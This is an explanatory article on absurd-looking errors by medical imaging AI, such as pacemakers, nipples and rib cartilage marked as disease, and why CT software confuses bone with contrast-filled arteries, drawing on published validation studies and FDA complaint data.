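# Nonsensical Errors by Medical Image-Reading AI and What They Reveal

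## What is a nonsensical error, and how does software read a scan?

Medical image-reading software searches X-rays, CT scans and other pictures of the body for signs of disease. According to Knowable Magazine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use artificial intelligence by early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Much of this software is accurate, but some of its mistakes look absurd to anyone trained to read the same images.

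One such mistake comes from a hospital in Sheffield, England. A commercial program, Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection, checked a patient's chest X-ray for lung nodules, which are dense spots less than 30 mm across that can be early cancers. The program put its marker on the patient's pacemaker and missed a real cancerous nodule near the root of the left lung. Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) print the image in *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* and circle the missed nodule.

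A radiologist would not report that pacemaker as a nodule. It is a metal case that a surgeon places under the skin of the upper chest, with wires running to the heart. It lies outside the lung and appears over it only because an X-ray flattens everything in the beam's path into one picture. Metal blocks X-rays far more than tissue does, so the case comes out almost white, with clean manufactured edges and trailing wires, unlike any tumour. Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Spectrum*, describe similar mistakes by another company's program, InferRead, which misidentified nipple shadows, catheter material and needles as nodules. The researchers write that radiologists seldom make these mistakes because they easily recognise the objects.

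### What counts as nonsensical

A nonsensical error is a mistake that a trained reader would recognize at a glance as anatomically or clinically impossible or absurd. A reader is a person who interprets medical images, usually a radiologist.

Unlike nonsensical errors, most mistakes people make in radiology are missed findings. *AI-Based Detection, Classification and Prediction/Prognosis in Medical Imaging* (2021) puts these at 71% of all errors in diagnostic radiology. In 60% of those misses, the reader looked at the abnormality without seeing it. In the rest, the search was incomplete, perhaps because the reader relaxed after finding one abnormality, or because a lung nodule sat at the edge of a CT scan of the abdomen. Even good readers regularly miss things. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examined a set of chest X-rays that contained 65 nodules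 or masses. Radiologists in a large US screening trial had missed eight of them, and an AI program found seven of those eight. In an ordinary miss, the reader fails to pick out something faint or half-hidden from its background, and a colleague who looks again can see how it happened.

Borderline calls are a separate category. In one case from *Clinical outcomes and actual consequence of lung nodules incidentally detected*, an AI program marked a small spot on a 71-year-old woman's chest X-ray and gave it an abnormality score of 17%. A CT scan showed a bone island, a harmless dense patch inside her fourth rib. The program was wrong, but proving it took a CT scan, which a careful radiologist might also have requested. Of the 73 patients in that study, 22 had no nodule where the program had marked one. Doctors confirmed this by CT in 15 cases and by a later X-ray in the other seven.

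A nonsensical error also differs from a crash, in which the program gives no answer and everyone can see that it has failed. The Samsung program processed every X-ray it received in Sheffield, and it marked the pacemaker in the same format it uses for a cancer. Evaluators often count the two kinds of failure separately. When researchers gave an AI program ten mock versions of the exam that British radiologists sit, they calculated one of its scores without the images it could not interpret. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI comes up short in radiology qualifying exams* reported that the program's accuracy on that measure was 79.5%, compared with 84.8% for the average radiologist.

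The definition mentions the reader because the program's output doesn't distinguish a nonsensical error from any other false alarm. The program draws the same kind of circle on a pacemaker as on a bone island, but a trained person can reject the one on the pacemaker more easily. Whether an error counts as nonsensical therefore depends on both the program and the reader, and can change if either does.

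Obviousness also comes in degrees, and the mock examination gives a rough measure of it. One of its X-rays showed a pelvis with Paget's disease, a disorder that enlarges and distorts bone, and 96% of the radiologists identified it. The program returned "normal" because its makers had not trained it to find Paget's disease. Calling that pelvis normal comes close to a nonsensical error, even though it is a miss and about 4% of the radiologists also got it wrong.

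People judge whether an error is absurd only by what humans can see. When software finds a nodule that a radiologist overlooked, people don't call the radiologist's miss absurd, however high the software scored the spot.

### From pixels to an alert

A detector is software trained to find one or a few kinds of abnormality and mark or score them. The Samsung program and InferRead are both convolutional neural networks, a design that *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains for radiologists.

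Such a network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. It passes small filters over this grid. Each filter is a smaller grid of numbers, typically three by three. At each position, the network multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products.

Suppose a filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in its middle column and 1 in its right column. Over an evenly grey patch, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch with brightness 10 in its left and middle columns and 200 in its right column, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. The filter therefore gives a large number at vertical edges where the picture changes sharply from dark on the left to bright on the right.

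The program stores these sums in a new grid, called a feature map, and usually sets the negative ones to zero. It then shrinks the map, often by keeping only the largest value in each block of four. The next layer of filters works on these maps of edges instead of raw brightness, so it can respond to curves and corners, and later layers can respond to larger shapes and textures. Lunit INSIGHT, a Korean detector for chest X-rays, has 34 convolutional layers, according to *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*.

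Each filter applies the same numbers across the whole picture. This is efficient, since a nodule can appear anywhere in the lungs. It also means a filter that responds to a bright round patch will respond to one over the lung, the shoulder or a pacemaker. The network can treat these places differently only by using patterns in the surroundings that other filters pick up.

The final layers turn the feature maps into scores. In *Estimating the Volume of Nodules and Masses on Serial Chest Radiography*, Lim, Cha and colleagues (2023) used the same Samsung program. It gives the whole X-ray a value between 0 and 1 for the probability of a nodule. It also gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, producing a map of the regions that contributed most. A threshold then converts the X-ray's score into a decision. Lim and colleagues used 15% and counted any X-ray with a lower score as negative. In Sheffield,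 the program returned a yes or no, the number of abnormalities, and a copy of the X-ray with a marker at each location. Other detectors draw a box or a coloured overlay.

Lunit's product also had a cut-off of 15%, which had given high sensitivity in internal tests. With a threshold this low, an alert does not mean that a nodule is likely. A score of 15%, taken at face value, means odds of nearly six to one against a nodule. The low threshold reduces missed cancers but produces many false alerts, which a person has to sort out. The FDA cleared the Samsung program for this kind of use, as a second reader that helps a physician review the X-ray.

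### What the labels teach

The numbers in the filters come from training, not from a programmer. Training depends on labels, the answers that people attach to the example images. A label may indicate only whether an X-ray is normal or contains a nodule, or it may also mark where the nodule is. Samsung's developers trained their network on 13,710 normal X-rays and 3,500 with nodules. InferRead's training set had more than 20,000 annotated images for each type of abnormality.

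During training the network scores an example, and a formula called the loss function measures how far the score lies from the label. Lunit's developers used a common one, binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the network's score and y is the label, 1 for an abnormality and 0 for none. If the network gives a normal X-ray a score of 0.9, the loss is 2.30. A score of 0.1 for the same X-ray brings it down to 0.11. The training program then works out how a small change in each number in the network would alter the loss, and shifts each number a little in the direction that reduces it:

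w ← w − α × ∂L/∂w

Here, w is any one of those numbers, and α is the size of the step. A network has millions of these numbers, and the program repeats the adjustment over many batches of images.

Yamashita and colleagues note that, unlike older methods, this procedure does not require people to design image features by hand, or necessarily require experts to outline organs or tumours. That saves a great deal of labour, but it also means the network is not given information about where the lung ends, what a rib is, or that some patients have metal in their chests. It learns these distinctions only to the extent that they lower the loss on the training images. If pacemakers are rare in those images, confusing them with nodules barely raises the loss. This is a plausible explanation of the Sheffield case, though nobody has traced that particular marker to its cause. Training can also reinforce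 a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection with the disease.

Radiologists know the patient's history and often have earlier images to compare. Maiter and colleagues point out that Samsung's developers trained the program on single X-rays, with neither.

### How researchers score a detector

Researchers score a detector by comparing its alerts with a reference standard, the diagnosis they take as true. It might come from a biopsy, a CT scan, a radiologist's report or a hospital's cancer team. The counts below are invented results for a detector that checks 1,000 chest X-rays for cancer.

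| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 15 | 98 | 113 |
| No alert | 5 | 882 | 887 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it does not flag, here 882 of 980, or 90%. A false positive is a finding reported where the reference standard has none, and the table has 98 of them. The false discovery rate is the share of alerts that are false, here 98 of 113, or 87%. Many papers instead give the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, here 13%.

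A detector with respectable sensitivity and specificity can therefore be wrong in most of its alerts when the disease is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had cancer and the detector's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would raise 150 true alerts and 80 false ones, and the false discovery rate would drop to 35%. Developers often test on collections with far more disease than a clinic sees, so a product can look much better in their tests than it does in use.

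Commercial detectors vary widely in accuracy. In May 2026 the Sheffield group published a comparison of seven of them on 5,235 chest X-rays, in which 1.4% of the patients had a cancer visible on the image. Sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% and specificity from 58.9% to 98.4%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*. Positive predictive values ranged from 1.5% to 28.4%, so between about 72% and 98.5% of positive results were false, depending on the product. All seven products carry the CE mark required to sell a medical device in the European Union (Hall, 2026, *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*).

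None of these measures separates nonsensical errors from understandable ones. A marker on a pacemaker counts as one false positive, and so does a marker on a bone island that only CT could identify. To find out how many false positives are nonsensical, someone has to look at where the markers fell on the images.

### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. One part converts the image into numbers, and a language model uses these and the user's request to write an answer word by word. The answer may be a radiology report, usually without a score or a marker on the image, so someone has to interpret the prose to test the model. Researchers at Kobe University gave six of these models 247 chest X-rays, 154 of them with a single nodule, and had two radiologists judge whether each output reported one. The prompt for five of the models asked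 for a "concise report" and did not mention nodules, and the sixth model had no prompt. Sensitivity ranged from under 1% to 27%, according to AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*, published in August 2026. The six included GPT-4o-mini and several small or specialised models, but none of the leading general models of 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what those can do.

### Better on average, and still wrong in its own way

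Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford University's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging, told Knowable Magazine in 2026 that even an AI system more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist will still make some mistakes that humans would not. He gives the hypothetical example of a detector that finds 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans, while radiologists find 90%. He argues that the radiologist will still catch some of the 5% that the machine misses, because human and machine intelligence differ.

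His percentages don't determine how many of the detector's misses the radiologist would catch. Among 1,000 nodules, the detector would miss 50 and the radiologist 100. If the two sets of misses were statistically independent, the radiologist would find 45 of the detector's 50. If the radiologist also missed every nodule the detector missed, the radiologist would find none of them. Langlotz is giving an expert's judgement with hypothetical figures, and testing it requires comparing human and machine errors image by image.

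## Which implausible mistakes have been documented?

### Normal anatomy taken for disease

The Samsung program that marked a pacemaker in Sheffield processed 5,722 consecutive chest X-rays that family doctors had requested between July 2020 and February 2021. Maiter and colleagues excluded no patients. They sent the program's results to a research archive, where clinicians could not use them, so its mistakes did not affect patient care. They compared these results with reports by the hospital's radiologists, 91% of which were written by seven chest specialists. The reference standard was the diagnosis of the hospital's lung cancer team, which found cancer in 92 patients.

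| | Samsung program | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays flagged | 999 | 171 |
| Cancers found, out of 92 | 56 | 61 |
| False positives | 943 | 110 |
| False positives as a share of cases without cancer | 16.8% | 2.0% |
| False discovery rate | 94.4% | 64.3% |

The program raised more than eight times as many false alarms as the radiologists and found five fewer cancers. A hospital that sent every flagged patient for CT would have done 999 scans based on the program's results and 171 based on the radiologists'. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because they could report any sign of cancer, whereas the program looks only for nodules, and 58.5% of their reports mention earlier images.

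Maiter and colleagues reviewed the program's markers on the 943 X-rays to find out what had triggered them. Normal anatomy, including harmless variants, accounted for 69.9% of these cases, diseases other than cancer for 31.2%, and technical factors for 4.8%. The shares total more than 100%, so some X-rays must have had more than one cause.

Maiter and colleagues include the end of a left first rib among their printed examples of false alarms that radiologists readily dismiss. This rib curves tightly over the top of the lung and meets cartilage near the breastbone. The junction often thickens and hardens with age, and on an X-ray it can look like a small bright lump over the lung. A radiologist can follow the rib to the lump, and there is usually a similar lump on the other side.

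In a less clear-cut example, the program marked a denser patch near the root of a left lung, formed by several ordinary shadows overlapping. Radiologists also have trouble with that region because so many normal structures overlap there. Both mistakes belong under normal anatomy, so the 69.9% includes understandable errors as well as nonsensical ones.

The program averaged 0.18 false positives per X-ray in Sheffield, within the range of 0.10 to 0.30 found in earlier tests on 800 X-rays from South Korea, Germany and the United States. But a far larger share of the Sheffield alerts was false, because only 1.6% of the patients there had cancer, whereas three-quarters of the X-rays in the earlier tests showed cancerous nodules.

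Some of the program's misses were also odd. Maiter and colleagues looked at 22 missed cancers that were visible on the X-ray, and 63.5% of them involved masses, which are larger than the nodules the developers had trained the program to find. A person asked to look for small lumps would probably mention a big one. Still, the radiologists' reports also missed a fifth of the visible cancers.

A second collection of false alarms appears in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025). This pictorial review draws on a study of a commercial program that looks for several chest diseases and flags anything it scores at 15% or higher. The X-rays came from people who were later diagnosed with lung cancer and from a comparison group without it. An independent consultant radiologist reviewed the program's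 false alarms and identified the structures that triggered them. The review shows seven examples, and the last column below gives the usual clues for recognising each structure.

| Structure marked | X-rays shown | How a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Nipple | 2 | It lies at the expected height, often with a twin on the other side |
| Breast | 1 | Its edge continues beyond the lung |
| Shoulder blade | 1 | Its border runs on outside the ribcage |
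| Companion shadow (soft tissue alongside a bone) | 1 | It forms a thin, smooth band parallel to the bone |
| Blood vessel seen end-on | 2 | It is a round dot about as wide as the vessels nearby, often next to an airway |

These pictures were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. Some of the errors are also more absurd than others. Nipple shadows resemble nodules so closely that hospitals sometimes tape small metal markers to the skin to tell them apart, and one patient in the review was wearing these markers. A shoulder blade is easier to recognise, and radiographers try to keep it out of the picture by having patients roll their shoulders forward.

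Still, dismissing every mark near a shoulder blade would sometimes be a mistake. The program marked a spot at the edge of an 85-year-old man's left lung, behind the shoulder blade and ribs, on an X-ray that the radiologist had reported as normal. Six months later, both the radiologist and the program suspected a nodule on another X-ray. A CT scan then showed a mass on the left side, which doctors confirmed as stage 3b lung cancer.

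CT avoids the problem of overlapping shadows by showing the body in thin slices, but software still confuses normal bone with injury on CT. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues (2025) tested a program from the Russian company IRA LABS that checks chest and abdominal scans for 16 kinds of abnormality. The research team included people from the company. They had the program and four radiologists read the same 229 scans from Spanish hospitals, and used the consensus of two more senior radiologists as the reference standard.

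In 32 cases the program outlined a rib fracture where there was a bone island, an image artefact, or the place where rib turns into cartilage. In one printed example, it labelled a dense patch in the front part of a right sixth rib as a healed fracture. The reader here already has the CT scan, unlike in the earlier case of a bone island on a chest X-ray, and can check whether the outline of the rib is broken. The change from rib to cartilage is even easier to recognise because it occurs at the front end of rib after rib. Fracture software has similarly mistaken growth plates in children's bones for breaks.

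Across all 16 abnormalities, the IRA LABS program produced 262 false positives, compared with 5 to 27 for each radiologist. But it missed far fewer abnormalities, with 161 false negatives compared with the radiologists' 470 to 562 each.

Rib fractures show the same trade-off. Nechaev and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The program that mistook cartilage for a fracture scored 0.90 for rib fractures, while the radiologists scored between 0.54 and 0.57. Part of this gap may come from reporting habits, since a radiologist who is looking for something else might not report an old, healed fracture.

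### Implanted devices taken for disease

Besides the pacemakers, the Sheffield examples include a breast implant that the program marked as a possible cancer. An implant is much larger than a nodule, has a smooth curved edge and lies in front of the ribs, and the patient can usually confirm having one. InferRead made a similar error, described earlier, when it marked catheters and needles as nodules. It is unclear how often the Samsung program marked devices, because the three broad causes in the Sheffield breakdown do not separate devices from other things.

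A researcher who compared only the alert with the diagnosis would have scored the Sheffield pacemaker case as a correct detection, because the patient had cancer and the program raised an alert. Maiter and colleagues avoided this error by checking where each marker lay and counting an alert in the wrong place as a miss.

In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024) call it a location error when the program correctly reports cancer but marks the wrong place. Any study that scores whole patients without checking the markers can count these nonsensical errors as successes.

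Metal does not always cause a detector to make errors. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues found that the program in their review correctly handled heart monitor tabs and leads, the wires that hold a breastbone together after surgery, and nipple markers. A handful of images is too few to establish how reliably it does so, but the results suggest that a program's performance with one kind of device is a poor guide to its performance with another.

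In some studies, this kind of mistake had little chance to appear. Sung, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, tested CINA-CSpine, a program that looks for fresh neck fractures on CT. The researchers, some of them from its maker, Avicenna.AI, excluded patients with orthopaedic hardware in the neck. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well the program finds fractures in ordinary necks, but the study cannot show whether the program mistakes a surgical screw for a fracture.

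### Image artefacts taken for disease

An artefact is something that appears in an image because of how the machine made it or because the patient moved, and that doesn't exist in the body. Technical factors like these contributed to 4.8% of the Sheffield false positives, or about 45 X-rays.

In an example from Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues, the program suspected three problems in a patient from the comparison group: fluid around the lung, lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, and partial collapse of the lung. The consultant who reviewed the X-ray attributed all three findings to underexposure. Too few X-rays had passed through the patient to the detector plate, which made the bottom of the lungs look whiter than it should, as fluid also does.

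A reader can check for underexposure by looking at the rest of the image. If the whole image is too pale and the spine disappears behind the heart, underexposure is a likely cause. This check takes more thought than recognising a pacemaker, and a hurried reader could make the same mistake.

In the neck CT study, CINA-CSpine raised a false alarm in 14 of the 173 patients without a fresh fracture. Sung and colleagues traced six of these to wear and thinning of the bones, three to old fractures, and three to artefacts, which included patient movement and an effect called partial volume. Partial volume occurs because a CT scanner divides the body into small blocks and gives each block a single brightness. A block that is half bone and half soft tissue appears as an intermediate grey, and a row of such blocks along a thin edge of bone can look like a crack.

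Readers distinguish fractures from artefacts by scrolling to the next slice or viewing the bone from another angle, because a real fracture usually continues and an artefact often does not. Most of these 14 false alarms were probably not absurd. In three of them, the first two radiologists had disagreed about whether the scan showed a fracture.

### One body part taken for another

CINA-CSpine also labels the vertebra in which it has found a fracture. Five of 186 labels were wrong (2.7%). The neck has seven vertebrae, which a reader identifies by counting down from the skull. The first is a ring and the second has an upward-pointing peg, so the starting point is hard to mistake. A surgeon who relied on a wrong label would look for the fracture in the wrong bone, although the box the program draws on the image would still show where it had found something.

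The IRA LABS program made a more serious mistake of this type when it labelled a blood clot as enlarged lymph nodes. The clot was in the patient's right pulmonary artery, which carries blood from the heart to the lung. The two findings need very different treatment. A reader can tell them apart because a clot lies inside the vessel, where it leaves a dark gap in the bright contrast fluid, while lymph nodes lie outside it.

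According to Nechaev and colleagues, the developers had trained the program to find enlarged lymph nodes in this region but not clots, and few of the training scans contained both. They add that the label might still have led a radiologist to the clot. On CT angiography, software has also mistaken bone for a blood vessel (see the next section).

The most widely reported allegation of this kind concerns Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) described a complaint about it that the FDA received in June 2025. The complainant called the algorithm faulty and wrote that it "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". The complaint does not mention harm to any patient.

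Sonio belongs to Samsung Medison, a unit of Samsung Electronics. The company told Reuters that the complaint "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to take any action. The US health department's spokesperson did not respond to questions about the program.

Recognising body parts is central to what Sonio Detect does. According to its FDA clearance document, the software identifies standard views of the fetus, finds anatomical structures in them and checks image quality. It assists people while they scan or interpret the images. They know where the probe is pointing and can see the neighbouring anatomy, so they should notice a label from a distant part of the body. A mix-up between two small brain structures would be harder to spot. The allegation, as Reuters quotes it, doesn't specify a body part or the number of scans, so it is impossible to tell which sort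 of error it describes.

A program that is working as its maker intends can also be expected to produce some wrong labels. AuntMinnie reported that the second version of Sonio Detect finds fetal brain structures with a sensitivity of 93.4% and a specificity of 94.9%. At those rates, it would miss about one in 15 structures that are present and report about one in 20 that are absent. A single complaint is therefore not enough to tell whether the program has a defect or is making errors at the expected rate.

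### What a complaint to the regulator can establish

The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries involving medical devices, but it cautions that a report cannot by itself establish blame. The reports are unconfirmed and often lack detail, and the agency removes trade secrets before publishing them. Several reports may describe the same incident.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. Only 115 of them, about 8%, mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming. Many of the devices do other jobs besides reading images, and a report may concern a hardware fault, such as a broken cable, rather than the AI.

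The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, but Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one real event. It attributed some of the others to how data appeared on screen and some to confused users. The company was judging its own product and declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each incident, so its count is not conclusive.

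Comparing the number of reports before and after a device gained AI does not establish whether the AI caused more errors. TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are, had been on sale for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. Over those years the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, but these totals do not show how many operations used the system in each period. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that the reports show only that a system was in use when something went wrong. Two patients who had strokes have sued Acclarent, an Integra subsidiary, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies this.

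The Sonio complaint is therefore weaker evidence than the Sheffield or Moscow findings. In those studies, researchers had the images and a reference standard, and they published examples that other radiologists can inspect. The complaint shows that somebody thought the program was mislabelling anatomy, but not whether it did, how often, or why.

### How common are these mistakes?

None of these studies gives a rate of nonsensical errors, but the Sheffield results set a rough ceiling for one kind. If normal anatomy played a part in 69.9% of the 943 false positives, that is about 660 X-rays, or 12% of those from patients without cancer. Nonsensical errors could account for most of these or a small fraction, depending on how many involved rib ends and how many involved confusing shadows near the root of the lung.

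The original radiologists' reports narrow this down only a little. Radiologists had reported an abnormality, later found to be benign, in 7.8% of the 943 cases. In the rest, only the program raised an alarm. But a radiologist who reports nothing at a spot has not judged whether a mark there would be absurd. A radiologist had also reported a normal X-ray for the man with the cancer behind his shoulder blade.

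Nechaev and colleagues graded the errors in their CT study by how much each one would matter to the patient. They rated 62.9% as minor, meaning that the patient's care would not change, 31.7% as intermediate, which usually meant an unnecessary test or follow-up, and 5.4% as major. The false rib fractures were absurd but rated minor. The major errors they list were all misses, such as overlooked liver masses, which are easier to understand but more dangerous. The grades therefore do not measure how absurd an error is.

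Nechaev and colleagues come closest to grading how obvious the errors are in a comment on a single scan, where the program had outlined two adjacent normal lymph nodes as one enlarged node. They write that a radiologist can recognise this error but that less experienced readers may find it difficult. A similar judgement on each of the 262 false positives would have given an estimate of how many were nonsensical.

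Research on breast screening has the same gap. Zeng and colleagues searched for studies published up to July 2022 that tested AI on mammograms from real screening programmes. They found seven, covering 447,676 examinations. Five reported the AI's errors as false positives or false negatives. Only one study, of 245 examinations, looked at where false marks fell on the image. Newer studies may have done better, but the large numbers in this field come mostly from research that did not record what the software had marked.

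The choice of images also affects the measured error rate. Sung and colleagues excluded scans too poor to interpret and patients with metal in the neck. Nechaev and colleagues excluded scans with severe movement or streaks from dense material, and patients in unusual positions. These are some of the images most likely to cause a nonsensical error, and hospitals produce them every day. A rate calculated from the remaining scans would probably understate the rate in ordinary use.

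The number of false positives also depends on the score threshold. Zeng and colleagues pooled results for Transpara, a mammogram program that scores each examination out of 10. False positives made up 72% of all examinations with the threshold at 3, and 11% with the threshold at 9. Nobody knows whether nonsensical marks tend to get low scores, in which case a higher threshold would remove most of them, or whether the program scores a nipple as highly as a tumour.

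To measure the rate directly, a panel of readers would have to look at each false mark and judge whether a trained person would reject it at a glance. This is possible with the Samsung program because it marks its findings on the image. A program that returns only a yes or no provides no marks to judge, and a model that answers in prose can report a nonexistent finding without pointing to any part of the image.

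## Why would software take bone for a blood vessel?

In CT angiography, a technologist scans the patient while injected contrast fluid makes the blood vessels bright. Doctors use these scans to find blocked or wrongly connected vessels and aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. In most places a radiologist can easily tell an artery from skull bone, but the numbers that software receives for the two can be almost the same.

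The closest documented case comes from a study of an aneurysm detector in Wuhan, China. Imaging Technology News (2020) reprinted some of the program's false alarms, and one image shows boxes on bone and on a fork in a vessel. News coverage of the study doesn't give the number of false alarms on bone, so the case illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is. On closely related questions, researchers have measured how well software removes bone from these scans and how often aneurysm detectors raise false alarms.

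### One number for each voxel

A CT scanner measures how strongly each voxel, or small block of the body, absorbs X-rays and gives the result in Hounsfield units (HU):

HU = 1,000 × (μ − μ_water) / μ_water

Here μ is the absorption of the voxel and μ_water is the absorption of water. Water therefore has a value of 0, and air, which absorbs almost nothing, has a value of about −1,000. Contrast fluid is bright because it contains iodine, and bone is bright because it contains calcium, but a voxel's value alone is not enough to tell which of the two absorbed the X-rays.

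*Deep Learning-Based Versus Threshold-Based Bone Removal for CT Angiography* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the brightness ranges of bone, calcium deposits and contrast-filled blood overlap. One bone-removal program tested in the paper treats voxels above 200 HU as possible bone and those above 450 HU as confident starting points. Contrast-filled arteries often fall between these values. The thresholds give only a rough idea of where the ranges overlap, since they are one manufacturer's default settings rather than natural limits of the tissues. An artery's brightness also varies with the dose and timing of the contrast and with the X-ray tube voltage, because the iodine in the contrast looks brighter at lower voltages.

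Partial volume, the blending effect that can imitate a neck fracture, adds to the confusion at the surface of a bone. If a fraction f of a voxel is bone with brightness B, and the rest is soft tissue with brightness S, the voxel's value is roughly:

HU = f × B + (1 − f) × S

Suppose soft tissue measures 40 HU, a moderately dense bone 700 HU and a nearby artery 370 HU. A voxel that is half bone and half soft tissue then has a value of 0.5 × 700 + 0.5 × 40 = 370 HU, the same as the artery. If the bone is denser, it can fill less of the voxel and still produce that value.

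| Brightness of the bone | Share of bone that gives 370 HU |
|---|---|
| 700 HU | 50% |
| 1,000 HU | 34% |
| 1,500 HU | 23% |

These are round numbers for illustration, but the same thing happens with any bone brighter than the artery, because some mixtures of bone and soft tissue are as bright as the artery. Most bones therefore have a thin outer layer of voxels about as bright as a vessel, and a plate of bone thinner than a voxel may be made up entirely of such voxels.

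### How clipping narrows the remaining gap

The inside of a dense bone is still much brighter than an ordinary artery, at perhaps 1,500 HU compared with 370. Developers often discard part of this difference before the network receives the scan.

Park, Chute and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Cerebral Aneurysms Using the HeadXNet Model*, describe this step for an aneurysm detector built at Stanford University. They raised every value below −300 HU to −300 and lowered every value above 700 HU to 700. They then rescaled the results to run from −1 to 1:

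x = (clipped HU − 200) / 500

Applied to the illustrative values, the formula gives:

| Structure | Original HU | Clipped HU | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue | 40 | 40 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary artery | 370 | 370 | 0.34 |
| Unusually bright artery | 750 | 700 | 1.00 |
| Moderately dense bone | 700 | 700 | 1.00 |
| Dense bone | 1,500 | 700 | 1.00 |

Clipping shrinks the gap between the ordinary artery and the dense bone from 1,130 HU to 330 HU, and eliminates it for an artery above 700 HU. Most arteries are still darker than dense bone after clipping, but the bone loses the extreme brightness that set it apart.

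Developers clip because a few extreme values would otherwise take up most of the scale and squeeze together the differences that matter. In *Shape Over Intensity*, Gokhale and Dhamne (2026) clip their scans to between 0 and 839 HU because they found that more extreme values mostly came from noise or artefacts. They then rescale each small patch of the scan by its own average and standard deviation, which makes absolute brightness even less informative. In a patch with an average of 60 HU and a standard deviation of 80, an artery of 370 HU gets a value of 3.9. In a patch full of bone, with an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 250, the same artery gets 0.28.

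Radiologists also work with clipped images. Their viewing software shows everything above a chosen brightness as pure white, so an artery and a bone can both look white. But a radiologist who is unsure can change the setting and look again, whereas HeadXNet always used the same limits.

### Why the skull base is the hardest place

The two internal carotid arteries carry blood to the front of the brain. Each enters the skull through a canal in the bone and then runs beside the sphenoid, a bone behind the eyes. In the canal, the artery lies against the bone, whereas elsewhere in the head darker tissue usually separates arteries from the skull. A voxel that is half artery at 370 HU and half bone at 700 HU has a value of 535 HU, so the border appears as a gradual change from bright artery to brighter bone.

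A reader can tell the artery from bone by scrolling through the slices. In the neck, the carotid is a bright round spot surrounded by soft tissue. The reader follows that spot into the canal and out again to see which part of the bright area is the artery. A piece of bone does not form a continuous tube across slices.

Many detectors receive too little of the scan at once to do the same. HeadXNet processed 16 slices at a time, out of an average of 373 per scan. With slices 1 to 1.25 mm thick and no overlap, each block covered 16 to 20 mm of the patient's height. Park and colleagues joined the results for successive blocks end to end. The network could use almost the full width of the head, but it could not follow a carotid from the neck into the brain.

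An experiment in Cologne tested the effect of a larger block. *Fully automated detection and segmentation of intracranial aneurysms in subarachnoid hemorrhage* (Shahzad, Pennig and colleagues, 2020) compared a network trained on cubes 25 voxels (12.5 mm) wide with one trained on cubes 45 voxels (22.5 mm) wide. On scans from 68 patients with 79 aneurysms, the larger cubes reduced false positives from 142 to 48, or from 2.10 to 0.71 per scan, but also reduced the number of aneurysms found from 60 to 55. The researchers had already removed everything outside the brain from the images, so the drop in false positives probably had more to do with vessels than with the skull.

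Aneurysms of the internal carotid are also harder for software to find. In a separate test, the final version of the Cologne program, which combined several networks, found 70% of them. It found 88% of those on the middle cerebral artery, which runs through the brain, away from the skull base. *A clinically applicable deep-learning model for detecting intracranial aneurysm* (Shi, Miao and colleagues, 2020) reports 60.6% and 87.5% for the same two arteries in one of its test groups. Nearby bone would explain this pattern, but so might the carotid's sharp bends or a larger share of small aneurysms.

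### Taking the bone out of the picture

One way to avoid the problem is to delete the bone before anyone examines the vessels. The older method uses brightness thresholds. The program that Wang and colleagues tested starts from voxels above 450 HU and grows through neighbouring voxels above 200 HU, adjusting its threshold to the local brightness. It then trims thin bridges, fills holes and keeps the largest connected piece as the skull.

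An artery of 370 HU that touches the skull is above the lower threshold, so the growing region can spread into it, and the program then deletes part of the artery along with the bone. A higher threshold would prevent this but leave more fragments of bone, which can look like vessels in the finished image. Wang and colleagues write that these failures are worst at the skull base.

A deep-learning program learns from example scans which bright voxels belong to bone. The one in this study, from the Chinese company Neusoft, receives full-width blocks of 32 slices. It produces an outline of the skull and an image with the bone suppressed, and it uses the outline to reduce partial-volume errors at the edge of the bone.

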